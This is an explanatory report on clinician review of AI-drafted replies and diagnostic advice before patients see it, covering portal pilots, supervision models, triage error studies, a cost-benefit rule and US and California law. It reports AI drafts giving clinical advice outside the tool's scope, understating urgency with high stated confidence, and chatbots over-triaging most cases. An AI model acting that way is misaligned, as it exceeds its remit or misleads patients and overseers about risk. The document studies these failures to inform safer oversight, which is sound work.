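# Clinician review of AI-generated diagnoses and treatment advice before patients see it

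## What it means for a clinician to control release

Clinician review of AI-generated advice is a safety practice in which a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional checks what an AI system has written about a patient's health before the patient reads it. The practice entered routine care in 2023, when Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, began building language models into the inbox where clinicians answer their patients. AI systems now also interview patients, propose diagnoses and recommend treatment. A clinician gate is a step at which the AI's output cannot reach the patient until a licensed clinician releases it.

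### From the portal to the reply

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange from a study at UC San Diego Health in which a doctor controlled whether an AI-written reply reached the patient. The patient wrote to the doctor through the patient portal, the secure website or app where patients read their records and exchange messages with their clinic. Judging from the replies, the patient's knee had stopped hurting, their elbow hurt, and they were waiting for test results. The software passed the message to a language model, and a draft (AI-written text meant for a patient that nobody has yet released) appeared in the doctor's inbox, usually in less than a minute. If the draft took more than four minutes, the doctor saw only the patient's message.

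The draft was 103 words long. It opened with a friendly line about the knee, suggested an x-ray or physical therapy as possibilities to decide on at the coming appointment, and explained where the test results would appear. The doctor could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The doctor sent a 59-word reply that kept only the draft's first sentence about the knee. The doctor then wrote that x-rays would probably not show much unless there had been a fall or a blow, and that a good examination should come first. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that the draft's x-ray suggestion was clinical advice, which was outside the tool's scope.

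The reply ended with a notice that AI had helped produce the message and that the doctor had reviewed and edited it. The software adds this notice by default, and a version of it already appeared at the end of the unedited draft, so it is not evidence of how closely anyone read the draft.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The software sorted each patient's message into one of four groups: general, results, medications or paperwork. It then gave the model that group's standing instructions, the message, and items from the chart such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. The clinician saw the model's draft next to the message but could not send it directly. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but fewer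 than half of those, or about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of its wording.

Some patient messages never get an AI draft. The Stanford pilot reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) excluded messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments and messages sent on a patient's behalf. Because of these exclusions and technical failures, a quarter of the replies in the pilot had no draft.

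The models in these pilots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, and their mistakes are a poor guide to what a current model would get wrong. The pilots are still relevant for where they place the clinician, who reviews the draft before the patient sees it.

### What a reviewer can do

The reviewer is the clinician who decides what happens to a draft. They can approve it, edit it, hold it, or replace the message with a call or a visit.

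Approving a draft means sending it unchanged. This was rare in the early pilots. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports a near-universal need for edits before sending. Approval is also the hardest action to judge from outside, because the sent message can be the same whether the clinician read the draft carefully and found nothing wrong or did not read it at all.

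Edits range from a changed word to a complete rewrite, and small edits can matter. In an example from the Dutch hospital, a patient who had caught norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft's answer was to wait until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added what the clinic could do if the value was high.

A reviewer holds a draft when it depends on information that is in neither the patient's message nor the chart. Sometimes the reviewer holds only part of it. Another of the San Diego patients had lost weight on a prescribed drug and wrote that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose available. The draft included an offer to write the new prescription and advice to book an appointment about the change. The doctor kept most of the message, including the pleasantries, but removed the offer. The doctor then explained a worry about the dose's strength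 and side effects and asked what the patient thought, leaving the decision about the drug open.

Some messages should not be answered in writing at all. Liu, Waselewski and colleagues (2025), in *Use of and Medical Decision-Making in Portal Messages*, studied what patients with type 2 diabetes write to a large academic medical center. One patient reported two days of heart fluttering with shortness of breath and tiredness, and asked whether to go to the hospital or keep watching it for another day or two. Even a good draft reply is not enough here, because the clinician needs answers from the patient at once and cannot know when the patient will next open the portal. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, recommends a clear escalation route for patient messages alongside review of every draft. But a phone call may not reach the patient promptly either.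 Another patient in the study by Liu and colleagues was at work, could not answer the phone before five, and asked the clinic to put its questions in the portal.

The two buttons in San Diego both lead to a written reply, so a doctor who wants to phone the patient has to leave the drafting tool. Statistics can easily miss such decisions. Garcia and colleagues report that clinicians used 20% of the available drafts on average, but that is a share of replies, so it leaves out clinicians who read the draft, found it inadequate and called the patient.

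### Software for the clinician and software for the patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations about an individual's care. *The Basics*, a page from the US government's health IT office, applies the term to alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, sets of standard orders, documentation templates and help with diagnosis, and lists patients among the users.

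The important difference in release is who reads the output. A program might use a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to produce a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them. A doctor can weigh the list against the examination and discard half of it, but a patient can't filter it this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also distinguishes between these readers. Its guidance for software makers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excludes some tools that make recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device, but includes tools that make them to patients or caregivers.

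Drafted replies fall between the two because they are addressed to the patient but read first by a clinician. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues consider their tool administrative and write that it provides no clinical decision support. That description is fair for a draft about paperwork but fits the elbow draft from San Diego poorly. A suggestion to consider an x-ray is a recommendation about one person's care, whatever the vendor built the tool to do.

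### Five arrangements, from most control to least

A clinician has the most control when only the clinician sees the AI's output. The FDA gives the example of software that offers a professional a prioritized list of treatments for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The patient doesn't see the list, and hears the clinician's own conclusion when the clinician is ready to give it. The AI can still influence that conclusion, but it doesn't draft a message to the patient.

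In pre-release review, the AI writes for the patient, and a clinician reviews every output before the patient sees it. The patient gets one message, after the review, and never learns what the draft said. In San Diego, the draft was ready within a minute, but the reply could not be sent until the doctor had reviewed it. Some systems require review for only part of a conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's g-AMIE, which interviews the patient freely but withholds individualized medical advice (a diagnosis or care recommendation tailored to that patient) until a physician authorizes it.

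Under live supervision, a clinician watches the AI talk with the patient and can stop it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this in a Boston primary care clinic with AMIE, Google's interviewing system without that restriction. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician followed each chat through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, with instructions to interrupt in any of four cases:

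- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the exchange with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgment
- a request from the patient to end the session

Patients saw everything AMIE wrote as it appeared, including possible diagnoses, which it framed as matters to discuss at the visit. After the chat, the supervising physician talked with the patient on the same video call and was expected to correct any errors.

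The supervisors never had to stop a chat. This is encouraging, but 100 chats without a stop are still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The number of stops does not measure errors, because mistakes that did not require an interruption were to be discussed after the chat. Even when a supervisor stops a chat, the patient has already read the earlier messages.

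In retrospective review, the patient receives the output first and the clinician checks all or a sample of it later. One pilot of AI prescribing in Utah switches to this after physicians have approved every prescription for its first 100 patients. If the clinician finds a mistake, the clinic can send a correction, phone the patient or cancel a prescription. Whether that helps depends on what the patient has done in the meantime. A correction that arrives after a few days will usually be soon enough if the advice was to book a routine blood test, but not if it was to double a dose of insulin.

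Direct release is at the far end, where the patient gets the output and no clinician is assigned to check it. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) mentions an FDA-cleared tool, operated by a technician, that diagnoses the eye disease diabetic retinopathy by itself instead of advising an eye specialist. The paper's reason for wanting such a tool is that patients may have difficulty getting to a specialist. Without it, those patients may go undiagnosed.

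One product can use several of these arrangements at once. In the Boston study, the possible diagnoses went to the patient under live supervision, and to the treating clinician before the visit, with a transcript and a summary of the chat. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it because the researchers kept it for their own comparison. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a clinic releases each kind of output than how it supervises the AI as a whole.

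### Two reasons to have a gate

Clinics want a clinician to control release partly to stop harmful errors. The catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer corrects or stops, measures how well this works. The main threat to it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A drafted reply gives the reviewer a single answer. The FDA considered automation bias more likely when software does this instead of offering a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, a summary of the agency's 2022 guidance.

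The other reason for a clinician to control release is that even an accurate message can be a terrible way to find out about a tumor. Patients should hear bad or uncertain news in a conversation with someone who can explain it, take questions and notice how they are coping.

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of fault in the 201 drafts they examined at Ohio State University for *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*. Two primary care physicians read each draft beside the patient's message, without the rest of the chart. They found that the information in 89 drafts was wrong, did not suit the context, or missed what the patient had asked. Another problem, found in 39 drafts, was moving to next steps too early or proposing unsuitable ones. Emotion came up much less often, and the drafts handled it poorly 17 times and well nine times. A reviewer who checks only for false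 statements would miss most of the faults involving next steps and emotion.

Clinician review can therefore stop errors in AI messages and still leave patients without a timely conversation about their results. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a patient who did not understand a chest x-ray report wrote in to ask whether the pneumonia was gone and whether there were other problems. The report had arrived before any explanation. This is common in the United States, where federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act push clinics to release test results without delay. If an AI had drafted the answer to that patient, a reviewer could have removed every mistake from it, but the patient would still have first read the report alone. Reviewing AI messages does not control when test results reach the portal separately.

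A doctor can also provide the conversation but miss the error, for example by phoning the patient, taking time over the questions and passing on the AI's wrong diagnosis. Live supervision tends to favor the conversation over catching errors before patients see them. In Boston, a physician spoke with each patient immediately after the chat, which is close to ideal for the conversation, but by then the patient had read what AMIE had written.

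Bracic and colleagues also give the clinician two roles, though theirs are to keep patients safe and to earn their trust. They asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imagined visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash, and having a clinician present during the visit raised the chance that people would choose it by 18 percentage points. A reviewer whom the patient knows only from a line at the foot of a message may not earn the same trust, and cannot see how the patient reacts to bad news. A clinic therefore needs a rule about which findings may not be sent as a message, even after careful review.

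## Which outputs need review before release

Reviewing every AI message with equal care would use up clinicians' time and delay replies to all patients, including those with simple questions such as where to park. To decide which messages need review, a clinic has to know how often unreviewed messages would harm patients. Researchers have studied this by asking doctors to judge AI drafts as if they would be sent unedited, and by observing what happens when people consult a chatbot without a clinician.

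### Unedited replies to cancer patients

The best-known figure for unedited drafts comes from a 2023 simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist corrected the cases for realism, and GPT-4 replied to each. Six radiation oncologists then each answered 26 questions themselves, edited GPT-4's replies to the same questions until they were fit to send, and filled in a survey about each one.

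Doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 survey responses (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). These are percentages of judgments, not of drafts, because 56 of the cases were each rated by two doctors. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency wrong or failed to convey it. Errors of medical knowledge were less often the problem. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, and more likely to offer long explanations and self-care advice.

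The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts also stayed close to the originals in content. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment along with its wording, in which case an edited draft is not an independent second opinion.

The 7.1% figure is dated and comes from one old model, in a specialty where new symptoms are often serious. But replies that understate urgency still appear in tests of much newer models.

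### People using chatbots alone

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 222 patient questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, according to a summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). The same summary covers *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test built on real electronic consultations, in which a physician writes to a specialist for advice. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are difficult for a reviewer because a draft that leaves out an urgent test may contain nothing false to correct.

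Those studies graded the answers, while *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, examined what people did with them. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

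When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

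Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

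A clinic therefore can't use a model's score on complete cases to estimate its error rate on real messages, where patients leave things out. But the people without a chatbot did badly too. Across all the groups, participants chose the right course of action only 43% of the time. While a reply waits for review, the patient has to rely on their own judgment, as the people without a chatbot did.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it two days later, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of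 four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it under-triaged, advising less urgent care than the case needed, by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to problems that patients could have managed at home, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

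The 52% comes from two illnesses, each written up with and without test results: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage the patient in any of its 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. It did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, it identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

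The format of the test also affected the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the baseline versions of the 60 cases. With the original prompt, which demanded a single letter and banned clarifying questions, the models under-triaged in 17% of their responses to emergencies. The rate was 50% when they answered patient-style messages in ordinary prose and 21% when they answered the same messages with a letter.

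Every prose "miss" counted as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the models had actually told patients to be seen that day, often with instructions on when to go to the emergency department instead. A physician who checked two of these replies considered them safe and appropriate. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model would leave a patient with an emergency at home, although models had trouble with the asthma case without test results in every format.

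### What later models have changed

Newer models answer ordinary health questions much better than older ones. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote replies to representative health conversations, and other physicians compared these with replies from GPT-5.5 Instant. The reviewers rated the model's replies higher and found fewer missed red flags or referrals in them. In the two months before the June announcement, the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71%.

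Serious cases remain harder for AI models. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Major safety errors appeared in 3.3% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 6.0% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.0% from Grok 4.1. On the 50 high-risk questions, all of which called for an ambulance or an immediate trip to the emergency department, the models recommended less urgent care than needed 8%, 16% and 22% of the time, respectively. Because the researchers deliberately made a third of the questions emergencies, the overall error rates would overstate the risk in an ordinary clinic inbox.

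Chatbots miss psychiatric emergencies at a similar rate. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). Across the whole test, 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of trials, including all 23 missed emergencies. A clinic that reviewed only drafts with low stated confidence would have caught none of those 23.

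Models are also still poor at asking for information before giving advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed the patient's information in stages. Models given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented asked for more information only 33.5% of the time when that was the right step. When a user wrote only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 began with self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs, and asked the questions needed to decide what to do only at the end.

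The chance of a harmful draft varies widely by type of message, which a single average doesn't show. It may be well below 1% for a question about paperwork and several percent for a new symptom that the patient has only partly described. A clinic needs its own estimate for each type, made with the model it uses.

### A rule for deciding

Review does good when a draft is harmful and the reviewer catches it. It does harm when the reviewer spoils a sound draft. It also costs something on every draft, because the patient waits and the clinician spends time on it. For a given type of message, review before release pays when

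p·c·H > (1 − p)·q·G + W + R

where:

- p is the chance that a draft is harmful
- c is the catch rate
- H is the harm that a catch prevents
- q is the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound draft
- G is the harm that a spoiled draft does
- W is the average harm of waiting for the review
- R is the cost of the review itself

All the harms have to be in the same unit. One option is to set the harm of a missed heart attack at 100 and express everything else relative to it. On this scale, R is the good the clinician could have done for other patients in the time spent on the review.

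The table applies the rule to a new chest symptom and to a routine refill question, such as whether a prescription has refills left. The inputs are illustrative. The 0.071 is Chen and colleagues' severe-harm figure, which comes from cancer care, and the catch rate of one third is close to the rate measured in one test with planted errors. The other values are guesses.

| | New chest symptom | Routine refill question |
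|---|---|---|
| p | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| H | 100 | 20 |
| q | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| G | 100 | 20 |
| W | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Harm prevented, p·c·H | 2.37 | 0.033 |
| Harm from spoiled drafts, (1 − p)·q·G | 0.93 | 0.020 |
| What remains to cover R | 0.94 | −0.087 |

For the chest symptom, review is worthwhile if its burden is less than about 0.94 units of harm per draft, a little under one hundredth of the harm of a missed heart attack. A few minutes of a clinician's time is probably a smaller burden than that. For the refill question, review would not be worthwhile even if the clinician's time counted as zero. Even a perfect reviewer, who caught every harmful draft, would prevent 0.1 units of harm, and the waiting alone causes that much.

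The chest result is sensitive to p, though. If p falls to 0.033, the rate of major safety errors that Xiao and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5.5, review prevents 1.1 units of harm but causes about 1.47 through spoiled drafts and waiting, so it does more harm than good even before counting the clinician's time. If p is 0.08, the same model's under-triage rate on high-risk questions, review is worthwhile again as long as R is below about 1.25. The answer can therefore depend on whether the clinic treats "chest symptoms" as one type of message or separates the worrying ones.

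As models improve, a quick review that misses most errors becomes harder to justify, but one that catches more of them can still be worthwhile. At a p of 0.033, raising the catch rate from one third to two thirds makes review worthwhile again if R is below about 0.73. q also deserves more attention than it usually gets, because there is evidence that clinicians' edits can make good advice worse. In the chest example, spoiling one sound draft in a hundred does almost twice as much harm as the waiting.

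H is easy to overestimate because it should include only the harm of errors that reviewers catch, which may be milder than the ones they miss. For example, a wrong dose is easier to spot than a missing instruction to go to the hospital. The rule counts only harm from faulty advice, so bad news still needs a clinician whatever the result.

Some outputs are good candidates for direct release because a clinician will soon be involved. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 5,960 US adults were each offered one of three chatbots to help them prepare for an appointment, and clinicians rated the medical safety of all three similarly high. A poor suggestion about what to ask a doctor usually does little harm, because the doctor can correct it at the visit.

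### Why emergency advice should go out at once

Advice to seek emergency care is the clearest case for release without clinician review, because delay is most dangerous in emergencies and the usual error is sending a patient on an unnecessary trip.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that six out of ten such messages are unnecessary and each wasted trip does 2 units of harm. The other four patients have real emergencies, and waiting for a reviewer does each of them 10 units of harm on average. A reviewer who made no mistakes and whose time was free would prevent 1.2 units of harm per message by stopping the needless trips, but the delay would cause 4 units. A real reviewer would do worse, because they would sometimes talk a patient out of a trip that was needed.

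Chatbots err heavily toward caution, and the needless trips that result can add to crowding in emergency departments, which research cited by Hua and colleagues links to delayed care and worse outcomes. But a clinic can still send the advice without holding it for review if it alerts a clinician at the same time. The clinician can phone if the trip looks unnecessary, and a patient who turns back on the way to the hospital has lost very little.

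The AI should therefore be free to raise the urgency of a case on its own, but not to lower it. It can send "Go to the emergency department now" without review, but "This can wait until your appointment" needs a clinician's review if it concerns a new symptom, because missed emergencies are found among the replies that tell patients they can wait. All 23 misses in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues were recommendations to be assessed within 24 to 48 hours, so a clinic that reviewed only the drafts recommending emergency care would have caught none of them.

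Many replies mix urgent safety advice with individualized medical advice. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the prose answers recommended more urgent care depending on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. Holding the whole reply for review delays the part that might send someone to the hospital. One solution is to send a short, fixed safety message as soon as the patient writes, listing the signs that mean they should call an ambulance, and to hold only the individualized medical advice for the reviewer.

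Even then, review has to be fast. The chest example used 0.5 units for the harm from waiting. If that harm exceeds about 1.44 units, review does more harm than good, even before counting the clinician's time. Leaving a reply about chest pain in an inbox overnight could easily do that much harm. When review would take too long, a nurse can phone the patient instead of the AI's reply going out unreviewed.

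### Risk tiers at Included Health

Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes a working system that sorts patient messages by risk. The company provides virtual care in the United States, and its patients can message an assistant built on GPT-4. A classifier developed with 200 earlier patient chats labels each question as standard, high-risk or emergency. The assistant answers standard questions directly and passes higher-risk ones to human staff.

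Before launch, the company listed the ways the assistant could fail and tried to provoke those failures. It then gave the assistant to half of its patients between June and August 2025. For seven weeks, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read every clinical conversation daily. They judged 96% of the responses clinically accurate and found no diagnoses and no unaddressed safety risks.

The tiers reduced staff work, with the assistant immediately handing over 65% fewer standard-risk questions than before, and patients' ratings of the experience matched those in the comparison group, according to the company's announcement (Included Health (2026)). Unlike the gates in the portal pilots, this design releases answers to standard questions directly and reviews them afterward, while high-risk questions go to a person. The classifier serves as the decision rule, so the safety of the whole system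 depends on how well it sorts questions.

The guardrail sorted 80% of questions appropriately. It was probably overcautious in most of the other 20%, because it failed to trigger in only 1.7% of high-risk cases. In those cases, the assistant still gave accurate guidance and directed the patient to appropriate care.

### How a misclassified message escapes review

Suppose a patient writes that their inhaler is running out sooner than usual and asks for another. The classifier labels this a refill question and puts it in the standard tier. The AI explains how to request a refill, and the reply goes to the patient without review. The inhaler is running out early because the patient's asthma is getting worse. A nurse might well have spotted this, but no nurse saw the message.

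When a classifier chooses which drafts get reviewed, the catch rate in the rule has to be multiplied by the share of harmful drafts that the classifier sends for review. If it sends 80% of them and reviewers catch a third of those, the clinic stops about 27% of its harmful drafts. Training the reviewers doesn't help them catch the 20% that the classifier doesn't send them.

The messages that the classifier misses are also likely to be the ones that the AI answers badly. When a patient plays down a symptom or leaves out an important detail, the message looks routine and the AI is more likely to give a reassuring answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues saw something like this in borderline cases, where ChatGPT Health changed its triage level in 13.3% of responses when there was a comment from a friend or relative, compared with 3.3% when there wasn't. Slightly more than half of all the changes were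 toward less urgent care. If the same model sorts the message and writes the reply, a single misreading can cause both errors.

Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. Even the best model could rule an emergency in or out for only about half of users at a 5% error margin, given their demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers to red-flag questions.

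A clinic can allow for this by reviewing messages by default and listing the few types that may skip review, so that anything the classifier can't place goes to a clinician. The inhaler message would still skip review, because the classifier put it in the wrong tier with high confidence. Finding such messages requires reviewing standard-tier conversations afterward, and a small sample will miss most of them. At Included Health's rate, the guardrail would miss 17 of every 1,000 high-risk messages, and a clinic that read a random 5% of its standard-tier conversations would find about one of those 17.

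## What the law requires

A clinic that applies the rule above first considers the harm a message could do, whereas legal requirements mostly depend on who receives the AI's output and what a licensed professional does with it first. The law may therefore require review of a message that the clinic would release based on its own estimates, or allow the release of one that it would hold.

A hypothetical case shows how much each law requires. Suppose an AI drafts a 103-word reply, the length of the elbow draft from San Diego, and the advice in it is wrong. A clinician approves it unchanged five seconds after opening it. To read the whole draft in that time, the clinician would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times an ordinary adult's speed, and skip the patient's message. The clinician controlled the release but almost certainly didn't read the draft properly.

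### The US exemption for decision support

Software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment can be a medical device, which brings it under the FDA. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts, through the same Cures Act that pushes clinics to release test results promptly. The exemption is now in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. To qualify, a software function has to meet four conditions:

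- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

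The condition about images already excludes some portal messages. A draft that relies on typed symptoms and a blood glucose result can qualify, but one that interprets the patient's photo of a rash can't, because the FDA applies the condition to any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose, regardless of why it was taken. A draft that relies on readings from a continuous glucose monitor doesn't qualify either, because the agency treats those readings as a pattern.

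Software that advises patients or caregivers counts as a device because of the condition about health professionals. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk functions, so a vendor does not always need clearance. But a vendor whose software addresses patients must go through device regulation unless one of these enforcement policies covers it.

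The FDA's guidance has no example of software that drafts replies to patient portal messages. The closest example is software that gathers possible care instructions and medication needs after an operation to help a professional prepare discharge papers. The agency treats this software as exempt if the professional can review the basis for its output. Patients eventually read discharge papers too, so software that drafts replies for a clinician to review first could plausibly qualify for the same reason. If the software sent the same words straight to the patient, they would be a recommendation to a patient. A clinic that stops having clinicians review the drafts may therefore turn exempt software into a device, even if the code stays the same.

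The condition about independent review is harder for AI-generated drafts to meet. The FDA recommends that vendors describe the intended patients, the input data and how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include information about the particular patient, including any data that are missing or look wrong. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is not exempt, partly because the professional can't tell which variables influenced its recommendations.

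In the portal pilots, each draft appeared as finished text beside the patient's message. A clinician could check the draft against the chart and their own knowledge, but that is different from reviewing the basis for it. A vendor would be in a stronger legal position if the draft came with the chart entries and guideline behind each recommendation.

Urgent uses fail this condition because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours can't.

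The rules on urgent uses are awkward for a clinic that wants to send emergency advice immediately. Software that tells a patient to go to the emergency department performs a device function because it makes a recommendation to a patient. Alerting a clinician to a possible stroke is also a device function, according to another of the FDA's examples. A fixed list of emergency signs that every patient receives is easier to defend, because the software doesn't analyze anyone's case to produce it.

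### What changed in January 2026

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed limits with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a lightly corrected one on January 29. The FDA still listed the January 2026 guidance as final in September.

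The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still interprets the exemption as covering software that gives a professional options to consider, not software that gives a specific output or directive. But it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend a single antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

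A drafted reply usually gives one answer, so the change helps vendors of drafting tools, though perhaps less than it seems to. A tool that answers every kind of message can't be limited in advance to questions with only one appropriate answer. The norovirus draft from the Dutch hospital gave a single answer, and the clinician changed it. The software also remains a device in law, so the FDA could change its policy and start enforcing the requirements again.

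The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a doctor's five-second approval doesn't affect the software's status. The FDA doesn't check how long each doctor spends on a draft, but in its examples of exempt software it assumes a professional with "sufficient time and training". A vendor that advertised approval in seconds would therefore weaken its own case for exemption.

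The government can also withdraw the exemption from a software function that it finds reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Under the U.S. Code, it must invite public comment before issuing a final order, and it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the output. Logs showing many five-second approvals would be relevant evidence of whether they do.

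### California's notice and the exemption from it

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must include instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated the communication. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout a chat, and comes at both the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters don't need a notice.

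A clinic can omit both if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was under consideration in 2024, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024). It covers most of the messages a clinic sends if its clinicians properly review them first. The AI notice in the San Diego pilot would be optional under AB 3030 after such a review. Without one, the notice would be in the wrong place because it came at the end of the message.

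AB 3030 defines "artificial intelligence", "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "read" or "reviewed". Whether a clinician read a message is at least a yes-or-no question, and spending five seconds on 103 words is good evidence that they didn't. If they didn't, the clinic has sent an AI-generated message without the required notice, and the medical board can take action against a physician who broke the rule. But the patient sees an ordinary message and has no reason to complain, so the violation would probably stay hidden unless somebody examined the software's log.

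The exemption also gives clinics a bad incentive to call skimming "review" so that they can leave out the notice. Clinics that admit their reviewers only skim have to put it back, and disclosure can make some patients think less of a message.

### Judgment that a clinician exercises, or could exercise

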